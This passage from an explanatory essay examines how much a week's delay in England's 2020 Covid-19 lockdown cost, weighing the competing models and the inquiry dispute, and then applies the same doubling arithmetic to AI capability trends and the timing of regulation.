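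If the government instead keeps the original start date and adds two weeks at the end, the extension begins when infections are down to about 600 a day. Assuming they would otherwise have stayed at that level, the extension halves them and prevents about 26,000 infections in the three months after the original end date. That is about a seventh as many as starting a week earlier prevents, because the extension acts on a much smaller number of infections. It would prevent more if infections would otherwise have risen sharply on reopening. Knock and colleagues fitted a model to England's epidemic and also found that starting earlier helped more than ending later.

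### When the formulas fail

These calculations assume that the doubling time T stays constant while the government waits, which it can't do for long. At 3.5 days per doubling, 100,000 infections would grow to exceed the UK's population in under five weeks. The delay multiplier is therefore a good guide for delays of one or two weeks, but not for two months.

The growth may slow well before that because frightened people cancel dinners and work from home if they can, without being ordered to. If this lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 to 7 days, a week's delay doubles infections instead of quadrupling them, and adds two weeks of restrictions instead of four. The government's measure then also gets credit for some of the effect of what people were already doing. Critics of lockdowns are right to stress this, but waiting still adds infections until voluntary caution brings R below 1.

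Immunity also slows an epidemic, since people who have recovered are harder to infect. It did little to end England's first wave. Knock and colleagues estimate that by December 2020 only about 8 to 22 percent of people had caught the virus, depending on the region. But a small effect can matter when R is close to 1. They calculate that without the immunity from the first wave, R during the second lockdown would have been about 1.05 instead of 0.88, so infections would have kept rising slowly.

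The hardest problem for the case for acting early is that an earlier lockdown may postpone some infections that the arithmetic counts as prevented, because people who escape infection in the spring can still catch the virus in the autumn. Knock and colleagues accept that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the government could have avoided by bringing forward its autumn measures. Postponing infections still helps if medicine improves in the meantime. They estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from about 1 percent to 0.8 percent over the first wave, probably because doctors had learned to treat the disease and hospitals were less crowded. Vaccines came soon afterwards, but nobody could count on them in March 2020.

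None of the formulas is specific to viruses. The delay multiplier would apply to any part of AI development that doubles at a steady rate. The duration formula would apply only if there were also an intervention that made the quantity shrink.

### Why people underestimate the growth

These sums are easy with a calculator, but most people judge growth by eye. They tend to underestimate exponential growth because they extend it in nearly a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

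In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of an exponential process, as a series of numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives the example of an index that grows exponentially, from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. If nothing stops the trend, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980, which few people would come close to guessing.

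Wagenaar and Sagaria found a simple formula that fit the errors well. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b at each step (e is about 2.718), people extrapolate it as if the factor were α × e^(βb). The number α varied between individuals, and *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* puts it at 1 or a little above. The important number is β, the share of the true growth rate that people take into account. For most participants, it was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

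In the example b is 1, so the index grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. A person with α at 1 and β at 0.20 would project growth by a factor of 1.22 a year and predict about 400 for 1980, less than a fiftieth of the correct value. From a graph, the same person would predict about 180. The usual description of the bias as thinking in straight lines, if anything, understates the error, because adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times would give 613, which is higher than both predictions.

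In an epidemic, a β of 0.20 would make a doubling time of 3.5 days feel like 17.5 days. A person with that intuition would expect infections to rise by about three-quarters in two weeks, when they would rise sixteenfold. This extrapolates from a laboratory task, and no one measured β in government ministers.

More data do not correct the bias, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, so officials who wait for a few more points on the chart before trusting the trend may not project it any better. Living through an epidemic does not correct it either. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, participants still fundamentally underestimated the growth. Their estimates were closer with a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications, so exponential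 growth appears as a straight line. This fits *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), whose 521 participants extended linear trends accurately.

Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank exponentially instead of growing, such as 22,026, then 8,103, then 2,981, and asked for either a prediction or the year in which the series would reach a certain level. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. About a quarter of the students who made predictions got them right, and those who named a year did better. The Chief Medical Officer's countdown to the day London would run out of intensive-care beds presented the epidemic in a similar way.

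People also underestimate what a measure achieves. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which measures lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight. Over 30 days, that reduces a thousandfold increase to a thirteenfold one, although the equivalent drop in daily growth, from 26 percent to 9 percent, sounds like a limited improvement. More than 90 percent of participants drastically underestimated the number of infections after 30 days, according to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020). Asked how many cases the measures would avoid, most participants gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures.

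### Whether teaching people about growth changes their views

If people oppose restrictions partly because they misjudge how fast cases are growing, explaining exponential growth should increase support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested this in three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

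In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Conservatives guessed higher numbers than liberals for the early days and underestimated the growth more.

In the second study, a randomly chosen group read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants described the recent growth more accurately than a group that had not read the text, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

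In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, and then forecast the number 15 days later. One group first had to make four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Its forecasts were 173 percent higher than those of people who estimated only the final number. This group was also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis linked this support to the higher forecasts.

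The lessons changed people's views, at least for the moment. If they had no effect, differences in support at least this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). That is reasonable evidence of some effect, but the article does not state how much support shifted, and even a small shift can produce p-values this low if enough people take part. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a research note from Germany, also reports that a short lesson reduced the bias and raised approval of distancing.

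*Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, however, found that people with a better grasp of exponential growth were no more likely than others to keep their distance, and that worry was a much stronger predictor of willingness to take precautions. This is compatible with the result from Lammers and colleagues, who measured opinions about policy just after a lesson, whereas this study compared people who already differed in understanding and asked about their conduct. Someone may learn from a lesson that a lockdown makes sense and still visit friends that weekend. For a government deciding when to act, public support for the policy is more relevant than individual conduct.

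The bias probably does not explain why SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was too long. Its modellers calculated the growth with equations, but they started from the wrong number. Intuition is more likely to have misled the people who read their advice and saw a few hundred cases. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing down a prediction and later comparing it with what happened, which would help with both mistakes. An official who predicted in early March that cases would double in six days, when they were doubling every three, would have found after six days that they had quadrupled.

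## How much a week's delay cost in 2020

The delay formula assumes steady growth, but growth in March 2020 was not steady because people were already changing their behaviour. To estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, researchers have to reconstruct the actual epidemic and then simulate it with an earlier lockdown. The best-known estimate, which Hallett used, is that England would have had 23,000 fewer deaths if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. It comes from the model by Knock and colleagues, most of whom worked at Imperial College London.

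### Simulating an earlier lockdown

The model divides the population by age and stage of infection, and calculates how many people move from one stage to the next each day. A susceptible person may catch the virus, become infectious, and then recover or go to hospital, where some patients need intensive care and some die. The number of new infections depends on how many people are infectious, how often the age groups meet, and a transmission rate that changes over time. Care home residents and staff are separate groups. The team modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately.

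The researchers did not know most of these rates, so they searched for values that made the model match data from March to December 2020. The data covered daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys of blood donors. They needed several kinds of data because the same number of deaths could come from a common, mild infection or a rare, deadly one. Antibody surveys show roughly how many people have had the virus, including those who never took a test.

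Finally, they reran the fitted model with the lockdown one week earlier. This reduced the estimated number of deaths in England by 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the number with an earlier lockdown would have been between 15,900 and 38,400 (the 95% credible interval). The earlier lockdown might therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 deaths.

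A lockdown one week later would have raised deaths by about 84,000, to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). That increase is over three times the number of lives an earlier start would have saved, because the extra week of growth would have started from a larger epidemic. Knock and colleagues estimate that the later lockdown would have increased deaths by 117 percent in London, where the epidemic began about two weeks earlier than in most of the country, and by 248 percent in the North East and Yorkshire.

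The end date mattered less. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December (1,100 to 14,100). Ending it two weeks sooner would have added about 9,400, but the interval runs from 6,300 fewer deaths to 26,800 more, so the direction of the effect is uncertain in the model.

The team had published a first version in December 2020 as Report 41 of Imperial's Covid-19 series. It estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 36,700 to 15,700. The later article added data on deaths outside hospitals and care homes, and changed some assumptions, including how soon infected people pass the virus on. The estimate of lives saved rose only slightly, from 21,000 to 23,000, but the reduction in deaths fell from 57 to 47 percent. The credible interval covers only uncertainty within one version of the model, not how much the estimate might change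 if the researchers built the model differently.

### Why another study found a larger effect

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found a larger reduction using a simpler simulation in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England*. They estimated how fast confirmed cases grew before and after the restrictions, then simulated imposing the restrictions a week earlier. In that simulation, there were 74 percent fewer confirmed cases by the beginning of June.

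Part of the gap arises because one study counts cases and the other deaths. Care homes accounted for an estimated 28 percent of England's Covid-19 deaths by August, and Knock and colleagues found that transmission inside them kept rising after the lockdown began. A stay-at-home order does less to protect care home residents because they live together and need close contact with staff.

The studies also differ in which measures they move earlier. Arnold and colleagues move the whole response, including the advice of 16 March, so their simulation removes a week of growth from before people received that advice. The delay formula gives a fall of 74 percent for a doubling time of about 3.6 days. Knock and colleagues move only the lockdown, so that it covers the week from 16 to 23 March. Many people were already working from home and avoiding pubs that week, so there was less growth left to prevent.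 A fall of 47 percent corresponds to a doubling time of between seven and eight days.

The two estimates are therefore compatible. The larger one suggests that starting the whole sequence earlier, with advice first and a lockdown a week later, could have prevented more infections than only locking down earlier.

### Wood's reconstruction

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has argued since May 2020 that infections in England were probably already falling when the lockdown began. If so, the lockdown did not start the decline. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. They presented the paper at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, which published it with replies from other researchers.

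The usual argument for lockdowns has a flaw. It rests on the fact that in country after country, deaths rose until the government ordered people to stay at home, and then fell. The same pattern would appear even if lockdowns did nothing, because governments impose them as a last resort, only while deaths are still rising, and every wave falls eventually. Because deaths lag infections, rising deaths on 23 March also do not show that infections were rising that day.

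Wood works backwards from the deaths. Let F(s) be the number of people infected on day s who later die, and p(d) the share of fatal infections that take d days to kill. The expected number of deaths on day t is then

D(t) = Σ F(t − d) × p(d),

where the sum runs over all possible delays d. Death records give D, and studies of hospital patients give p. Wood then looks for the smooth curve F that best explains the deaths.

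With the delays that Wood and colleagues use, half of fatal infections take more than about 23 days to cause death. Deaths in English hospitals peaked around 8 April, only 16 days after Johnson announced the lockdown. Subtracting 23 days from that date suggests that fatal infections peaked around 16 March. This estimate is crude because some patients die much sooner than others, but the full calculation also puts the peak of fatal infections before the lockdown.

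The REACT-2 study supports this with different data. It tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms had started. If symptoms began 5.8 days after infection, infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown took effect on 24 March, and about a day before the government advised everyone to keep their distance. This estimate may be too early, because people had to remember when they fell ill, and some probably mistook an ordinary winter cough for Covid-19.

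Wood and colleagues applied the method to ten European countries and found that only two lockdowns, Belgium's first and Italy's second, coincided with the turning point in infections. In the other cases, infections peaked before the lockdown or, as in Sweden, fell without a full one. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns made infections fall faster. When Sweden and Switzerland did not lock down, they had longer waves with several smaller peaks.

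They also compare models with what happened in places that did not lock down. Imperial researchers had projected about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown, the scenario closest to Sweden's policy. Fewer than 6,000 people died. In December 2021, modelling for the British government suggested that restrictions against Omicron were urgently needed. Ministers declined to lock down, and far fewer patients needed hospital beds than the most prominent projections had indicated. These failures are a reason to distrust confident claims about what would have happened without a lockdown, though they do not show that the model of England's first wave is wrong.

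### Rebuilding the Imperial model

Knock and colleagues concluded in Report 41 that infections in most of England kept rising until the lockdown. Wood and Wit rebuilt the report's model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* to find out why it led to that conclusion.

In the original, the transmission rate follows straight lines that can change slope on only 12 dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit consider this too rigid, because they expect R to fall steeply at the start of a lockdown and then partly recover. At first, most infected people are confined to their homes and soon have no one left there to infect. A growing share of the remaining infections is then among key workers, who still meet others. A straight line through the lockdown cannot fit this dip and recovery, and an error there can distort the estimate for the preceding days.

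When Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a flexible curve, the estimate of R on the eve of the lockdown fell from well above 1 to about 1. They then corrected two delays in the original model. It used 4.6 days for the average time from infection to symptoms, although the study it cited gave a mean of 5.5. For the average time from symptoms to hospital, it used four days, which was its source's median, not the mean. Wood and Wit used 5.8 and 6.5 days instead. Longer delays mean that hospital patients were infected earlier, and the estimate of R now fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. The result held when they allowed the curve to be much less smooth.

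Their version has weaknesses too. It fits the hospital data imperfectly, partly because it leaves out infections that patients caught in hospital. Its early estimates for regions far from London are also doubtful, because it counts cases from elsewhere as local spread.

Wood and Wit also reject the estimates of lives saved. The model's transmission rate combines everything that affected the spread of the virus, including the lockdown, earlier advice, the weather and people's own caution, so the model cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in transmission in March. When researchers move "the lockdown" by a week, they may also be moving some of the effect of spring weather and voluntary caution. Wood and Wit conclude that the model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

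The published version of the Imperial article, which came out while their own paper was under review, kept the straight lines and the disputed delays but now showed R below 1 in London before the lockdown. In the Royal Statistical Society discussion, Pieter Streicher and Alex Broadbent of the University of Johannesburg saw this as vindicating Wood. They noted that successive Imperial papers had found larger and larger falls in R before the lockdown.

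### The replies to Wood

The most detailed replies in the discussion of Wood and colleagues came from Daniela De Angelis, Paul Birrell and Joel Kandiah of the University of Cambridge, whose unit had modelled the epidemic for the government. Wood had complained that their model held transmission constant until the lockdown, which forced modelled infections to keep rising until then. The Cambridge researchers revised the model to let transmission change earlier, and in one version added data on people's contacts. The estimated R then fell before the lockdown but stayed well above 1.

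They next tried Wood's own figures for the time between infection and death. R dropped much more sharply, but infections across England were still increasing when the lockdown began. R was below 1 before the lockdown in London, but not in most other regions. London had the largest early outbreak, so it can dominate a national average and make the whole country appear to have peaked. Luke Barratt, another Cambridge statistician, raised the same concern.

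Birrell and colleagues also tested Wood's method on simulated deaths from an epidemic in which infections grew until a lockdown and then dropped suddenly. The method put the peak four to five days too early because it fits a smooth curve, which blurs a sudden drop. Wood's own tests had suggested that the timing was reliable. The advice of 16 March came only a week before the lockdown, so an error of four or five days could change which of them appears to have made infections fall.

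De Angelis also pointed out that as treatment improved and more people died at home, a smaller share of infections ended in a hospital death. Hospital deaths would then undercount later infections relative to earlier ones, and correcting for this might move the peak later.

Ursula Berger, Göran Kauermann and Helmut Küchenhoff, of the University of Munich, reported that Germany fit Wood's pattern, with first-wave infections peaking before the lockdown. Nicholas Irons, a statistician at Oxford, replied that infections in the United States generally did not peak before restrictions began.

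Infections in London were probably falling before 23 March, since R is below 1 there in both the published Imperial model and the estimates by critics of Wood's method. In the rest of England, growth had slowed a great deal, but it is still unclear whether it had stopped, because the answer depends on a few days' difference in delays that nobody measured well at the time.

A random survey of infections in March could have settled the matter, but Britain did not take samples for one until 25 April. Wood and colleagues point out that laboratories could process over 6,000 tests a day by 20 March, and think a useful survey would have needed only a fraction of that capacity. De Angelis replies that the later national survey was very complex to set up. She also notes that when ministers decided on the lockdown, advisers could see only that deaths were growing rapidly. Even if Wood is right about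 the timing, ministers had no way to know it on 23 March.

### Earlier action or an earlier lockdown

The dispute is easier to judge as two separate claims: that earlier action would have saved lives, and that this action had to be a lockdown.

Wood's result casts doubt on the second. If advice, closures and people's own caution had already brought R below 1, a stay-at-home order was not necessary to stop the growth, and an estimate that attributes the stop to the lockdown is wrong. A week's delay could still have done harm, because if milder measures were enough, starting them a week earlier would have stopped the epidemic when it was much smaller. Wood's result may even strengthen the case for early action, because milder measures are less disruptive and a government could adopt them with less evidence.

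This reasoning fails if infections fell because the virus was running out of people to infect. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, suggested in the discussion that immunity might explain the early peaks. If so, earlier measures would mostly have postponed infections. In a simple model with R at 2.8, about 64 percent of people must be immune before an epidemic shrinks by itself. Wood and colleagues show that this share is lower if people differ greatly in how easily they catch the virus or how many others they meet, because the most exposed people become immune first. An estimate they cite for England lowers it to about 30 percent.

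Even that is more than the Imperial estimate that 8 to 22 percent had been infected by December, after a second wave had begun. Gupta objects that antibody surveys miss people whose antibodies have faded or who never produced any. But the Imperial model allows for fading antibodies, and such a large second wave is hard to explain if most of the country was already protected. At most, immunity may have helped somewhat in London.

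Many people stayed at home in mid-March because they had seen Italy's hospitals on television and knew that deaths were rising in Britain. If the government had issued its advice a week earlier, on 9 March, people would have been less frightened and the advice might have achieved less. Arnold and colleagues assume it would have worked equally well, so their figure is probably too high for advice alone.

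Some arguments for a lockdown do not depend on when infections peaked. Kevin Fong, Tim Cook and Charlotte Summers, doctors who helped to organise the health service's response, argued in the discussion that hospitals needed patient numbers to fall quickly. In January 2020, before the pandemic reached hospitals, 83 percent of their intensive-care beds were occupied. A slow decline from a high peak would have kept hospitals overloaded for weeks, and patients with other illnesses would have lost treatment too. Peter Goldblatt of University College London added that infections were still passing from people of working age to older people, who were much more likely to die.

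De Angelis and colleagues estimate that England would have had 178,000 more deaths (124,000 to 236,000) if there had been no lockdown and everyone had continued to behave as they did just before 23 March. For London, where infections were already falling, their model still gives 2,700 more. The London figure is more persuasive because it shows how a lockdown can save lives after the peak. The national total assumes that people would not have become more careful as tens of thousands died, which is hard to believe.

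A lockdown on 23 March may therefore have been justified even if infections had already peaked. But this defence rests on the state of the hospitals, which were in danger because the earlier measures had come late.

### The regulator's objection

Hallett found that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier. The summary of the inquiry's November 2025 report supported this with the claim that "modelling has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

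On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the inquiry that this wording conveyed too much certainty. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted the criticism in a public letter, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He agreed that "established" was too definitive and did not reflect the uncertainty in all modelling. The main report had said, more cautiously, that researchers "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. The inquiry has since introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries.

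Connah kept the conclusion on timing, pointing out in the letter that the regulator had not questioned it and that Hallett had based it on all the evidence she heard, using the model only as an illustration. This is a fair defence of the view that ministers acted too late, but a weaker defence of the precise claim about a lockdown. Connah refers to a consensus among the witnesses, but one of them was Neil Ferguson of Imperial, an author of the article behind the 23,000 figure, so his testimony is not independent of the model.

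The regulator had confirmed with Ferguson that the estimate takes account of the voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, though Connah says the article did not make this clear. The 23,000 is therefore meant to be the benefit of compulsion in that week beyond what advice was already achieving. Wood and Wit would reply that the model cannot separate the effects of compulsion and advice.

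### American counties and the cities of 1918

US research supports the claim about early action more clearly than the claim about lockdowns. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model to reported cases and deaths in more than 3,000 counties, with commuters carrying the virus between them. They estimated how transmission had changed in each county from the middle of March, then simulated the same changes happening one week earlier. In that simulation, the country avoided about half of its reported deaths by 3 May.

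This is close to the proportion that Knock and colleagues found for England, but the American study moved every change in transmission earlier, whether it came from government orders or from people choosing to stay home. The result shows how valuable it would have been for Americans to change their behaviour sooner, but not how a government could have persuaded or forced them to. In the discussion of Wood's paper, Irons cited his and Adrian Raftery's estimate that interventions of all kinds saved 860,000 American lives in 2020.

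American cities made their own decisions during the influenza pandemic of 1918, so their results can be compared without simulating an alternative history. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) studied 17 of these cities in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, held a large parade on 28 September and closed schools, churches and theatres on 3 October. St. Louis had its first cases on 5 October and introduced broad closures two days later. Weekly excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia peaked at 257 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and 31 per 100,000 in St. Louis.

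Those are extreme cases. Across the 17 cities, those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as the others, but their total deaths were only about 20 percent lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (Markel et al., 2007) also found that, among 43 cities, those that acted sooner had later, lower peaks and fewer deaths overall.

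Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic in U.S. cities*, explain that total deaths fell less than the peaks because many cities introduced their measures too late or lifted them too early, and infections then returned among people who had escaped the first wave. St. Louis had a second peak after it relaxed its rules. In 1918 no vaccine against the disease was on its way, so delaying an infection was less likely to prevent it altogether than in 2020.

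The cities mostly closed places where crowds gathered and did not order healthy people to stay at home. Their experience suggests that early action short of a lockdown can reduce deaths, at least from influenza. But because this was not a controlled experiment, other differences between the cities may also have affected how many people died. For example, the epidemic generally reached the east coast first, so cities further west had more warning.

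The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the research on Covid-19 measures in *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023). It found clear evidence that combinations of measures reduced transmission, and that they worked best when infections were still few. Social distancing and lockdowns had the largest effects. But most of the studies were observational, and governments usually introduced several measures within days of each other, so it is difficult to measure the effect of any one of them. The review supports the claim that early action works. It cannot show that England needed a stay-at-home order on 16 March, since a week of stricter advice and closures might have achieved much of the same reduction in transmission. It also did not weigh the benefits of any measure against its social and economic harms.

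## Whether AI capabilities and harms grow in the same way

Early action mattered so much in 2020 because infections doubled every few days and a fairly predictable share of them ended in death. AI researchers have found that a measure of how difficult a task AI models can complete also doubles at a steady rate. But it is much harder to predict harm from this measure than it was to predict deaths from infections.

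### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. There are more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which has the form

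p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon, which is always longer than the 80 percent horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

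METR's chart showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026 the models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

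The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that stays in proportion does not affect the growth rate, which is why an incomplete count of infections can still show how fast they are growing. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the error would not stay in proportion.

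### Signs of acceleration

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' results on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

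The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot see it. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure.

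OpenAI's data show a sharper change in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, the task it learns in the first stage of training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

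This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later training. A measure that missed most of that progress could just as easily exaggerate the recent gains. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the sudden bend, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

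Broader indexes of capability show no such break in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers offered an explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. They suggested that models may differ in how well they use the extra text they can write while working on a problem, so better prediction need not improve results by the same amount.

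### An 18-month wait

The delay multiplier, 2^(d/T), applies to time horizons, which have a doubling time, but not to loss, which falls by small amounts towards a limit. Suppose a legislature passes a rule for AI companies that takes effect 18 months later. If time horizons double every four months, they will double 4.5 times before the rule starts, growing about 23-fold. If models could complete eight-hour tasks when the legislature voted, models available when the rule took effect could complete tasks of about 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work.

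In early 2020, infections doubled every 3.5 days, so 4.5 doublings took about 16 days. With AI doubling every four months, an 18-month wait for a rule also spans 4.5 doublings. Relative to the speed of growth, that wait is about as long as a delay of just over two weeks in March 2020, and Hallett considered a one-week delay very harmful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that governments' first measures are already at least a year behind the technology. A year is three doublings, or an eightfold increase.

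As in an epidemic, the amount of growth depends heavily on the doubling time. If capability doubled every eight months, it would grow less than fivefold in 18 months. If it doubled every two months, it would grow 512-fold. The four-month doubling time is an illustration based on recent data, and nobody knows whether it will hold for another 18 months.

### Why harm may grow differently

A 23-fold increase in time horizon does not mean 23 times as much harm, or even 23 times as much useful work. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes written by AI agents, even though the changes had passed a standard set of automatic tests.

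*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Benchmarks suggest that models can complete tasks with 80 percent reliability that are 33 times longer than those they can complete as reliably in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google. Naam's figures imply that the models could reliably handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

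If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings of four months each, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best evidence against applying the four-month doubling time outside the laboratory. The evidence covers only a few months and two companies, and Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a different index.

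Even if models improve just as fast at real work, harm may rise more slowly. A criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails needs a model that writes convincingly but gains little from one that can also complete a month-long software project. The criminal still has to find victims and move the money. In cases like this, the number of criminals and banks' practices limit the harm more than the model's capabilities do.

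Harm can also rise suddenly while capability improves steadily. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps in a row, and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step half the time will succeed in one attack out of a thousand. At 90 percent per step it succeeds in about one in three, and at 99 percent in nine out of ten. Someone counting successful attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a sharp increase. Amodei describes something like this in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led governments to take seriously a risk that many people had doubted. A period with little harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if harm grew in step with capability.

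Such jumps are hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities OpenAI's models would gain at which level of loss. Epidemiologists had an easier task in March 2020 because they could estimate deaths by multiplying infections by an approximate fatality rate.

Defences may improve too. The owner of a network can use AI to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. If attackers' capability doubles every four months, defenders' capability doubles every five, and harm depends on the ratio of the first to the second, that ratio doubles every 20 months, since 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. After an 18-month wait, the ratio would be 1.9 times as high, while attackers' capability alone would be 23 times as high.

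However, better defences only help once they are put to use. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may take months to install it. New drugs take even longer, typically seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process by Amodei's estimate, so AI could help someone design a pathogen long before it helped anyone obtain a treatment. The defence argument is therefore fairly strong for well-run computer systems but weak for diseases.

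AI capabilities can grow rapidly while current risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July 2026 were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A similar judgement that the risk from Covid-19 was low would have been correct in Britain at the beginning of February 2020, when very few people had caught the virus, but out of date by March.

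### No reproduction number

Neely's doubt that AI has anything corresponding to R seems justified for most kinds of harm. Nobody has measured a reproduction number for AI harm. Several bad incidents in a month might reflect wider use, better reporting or a fault in one popular model, none of which implies that incidents will double again the next month.

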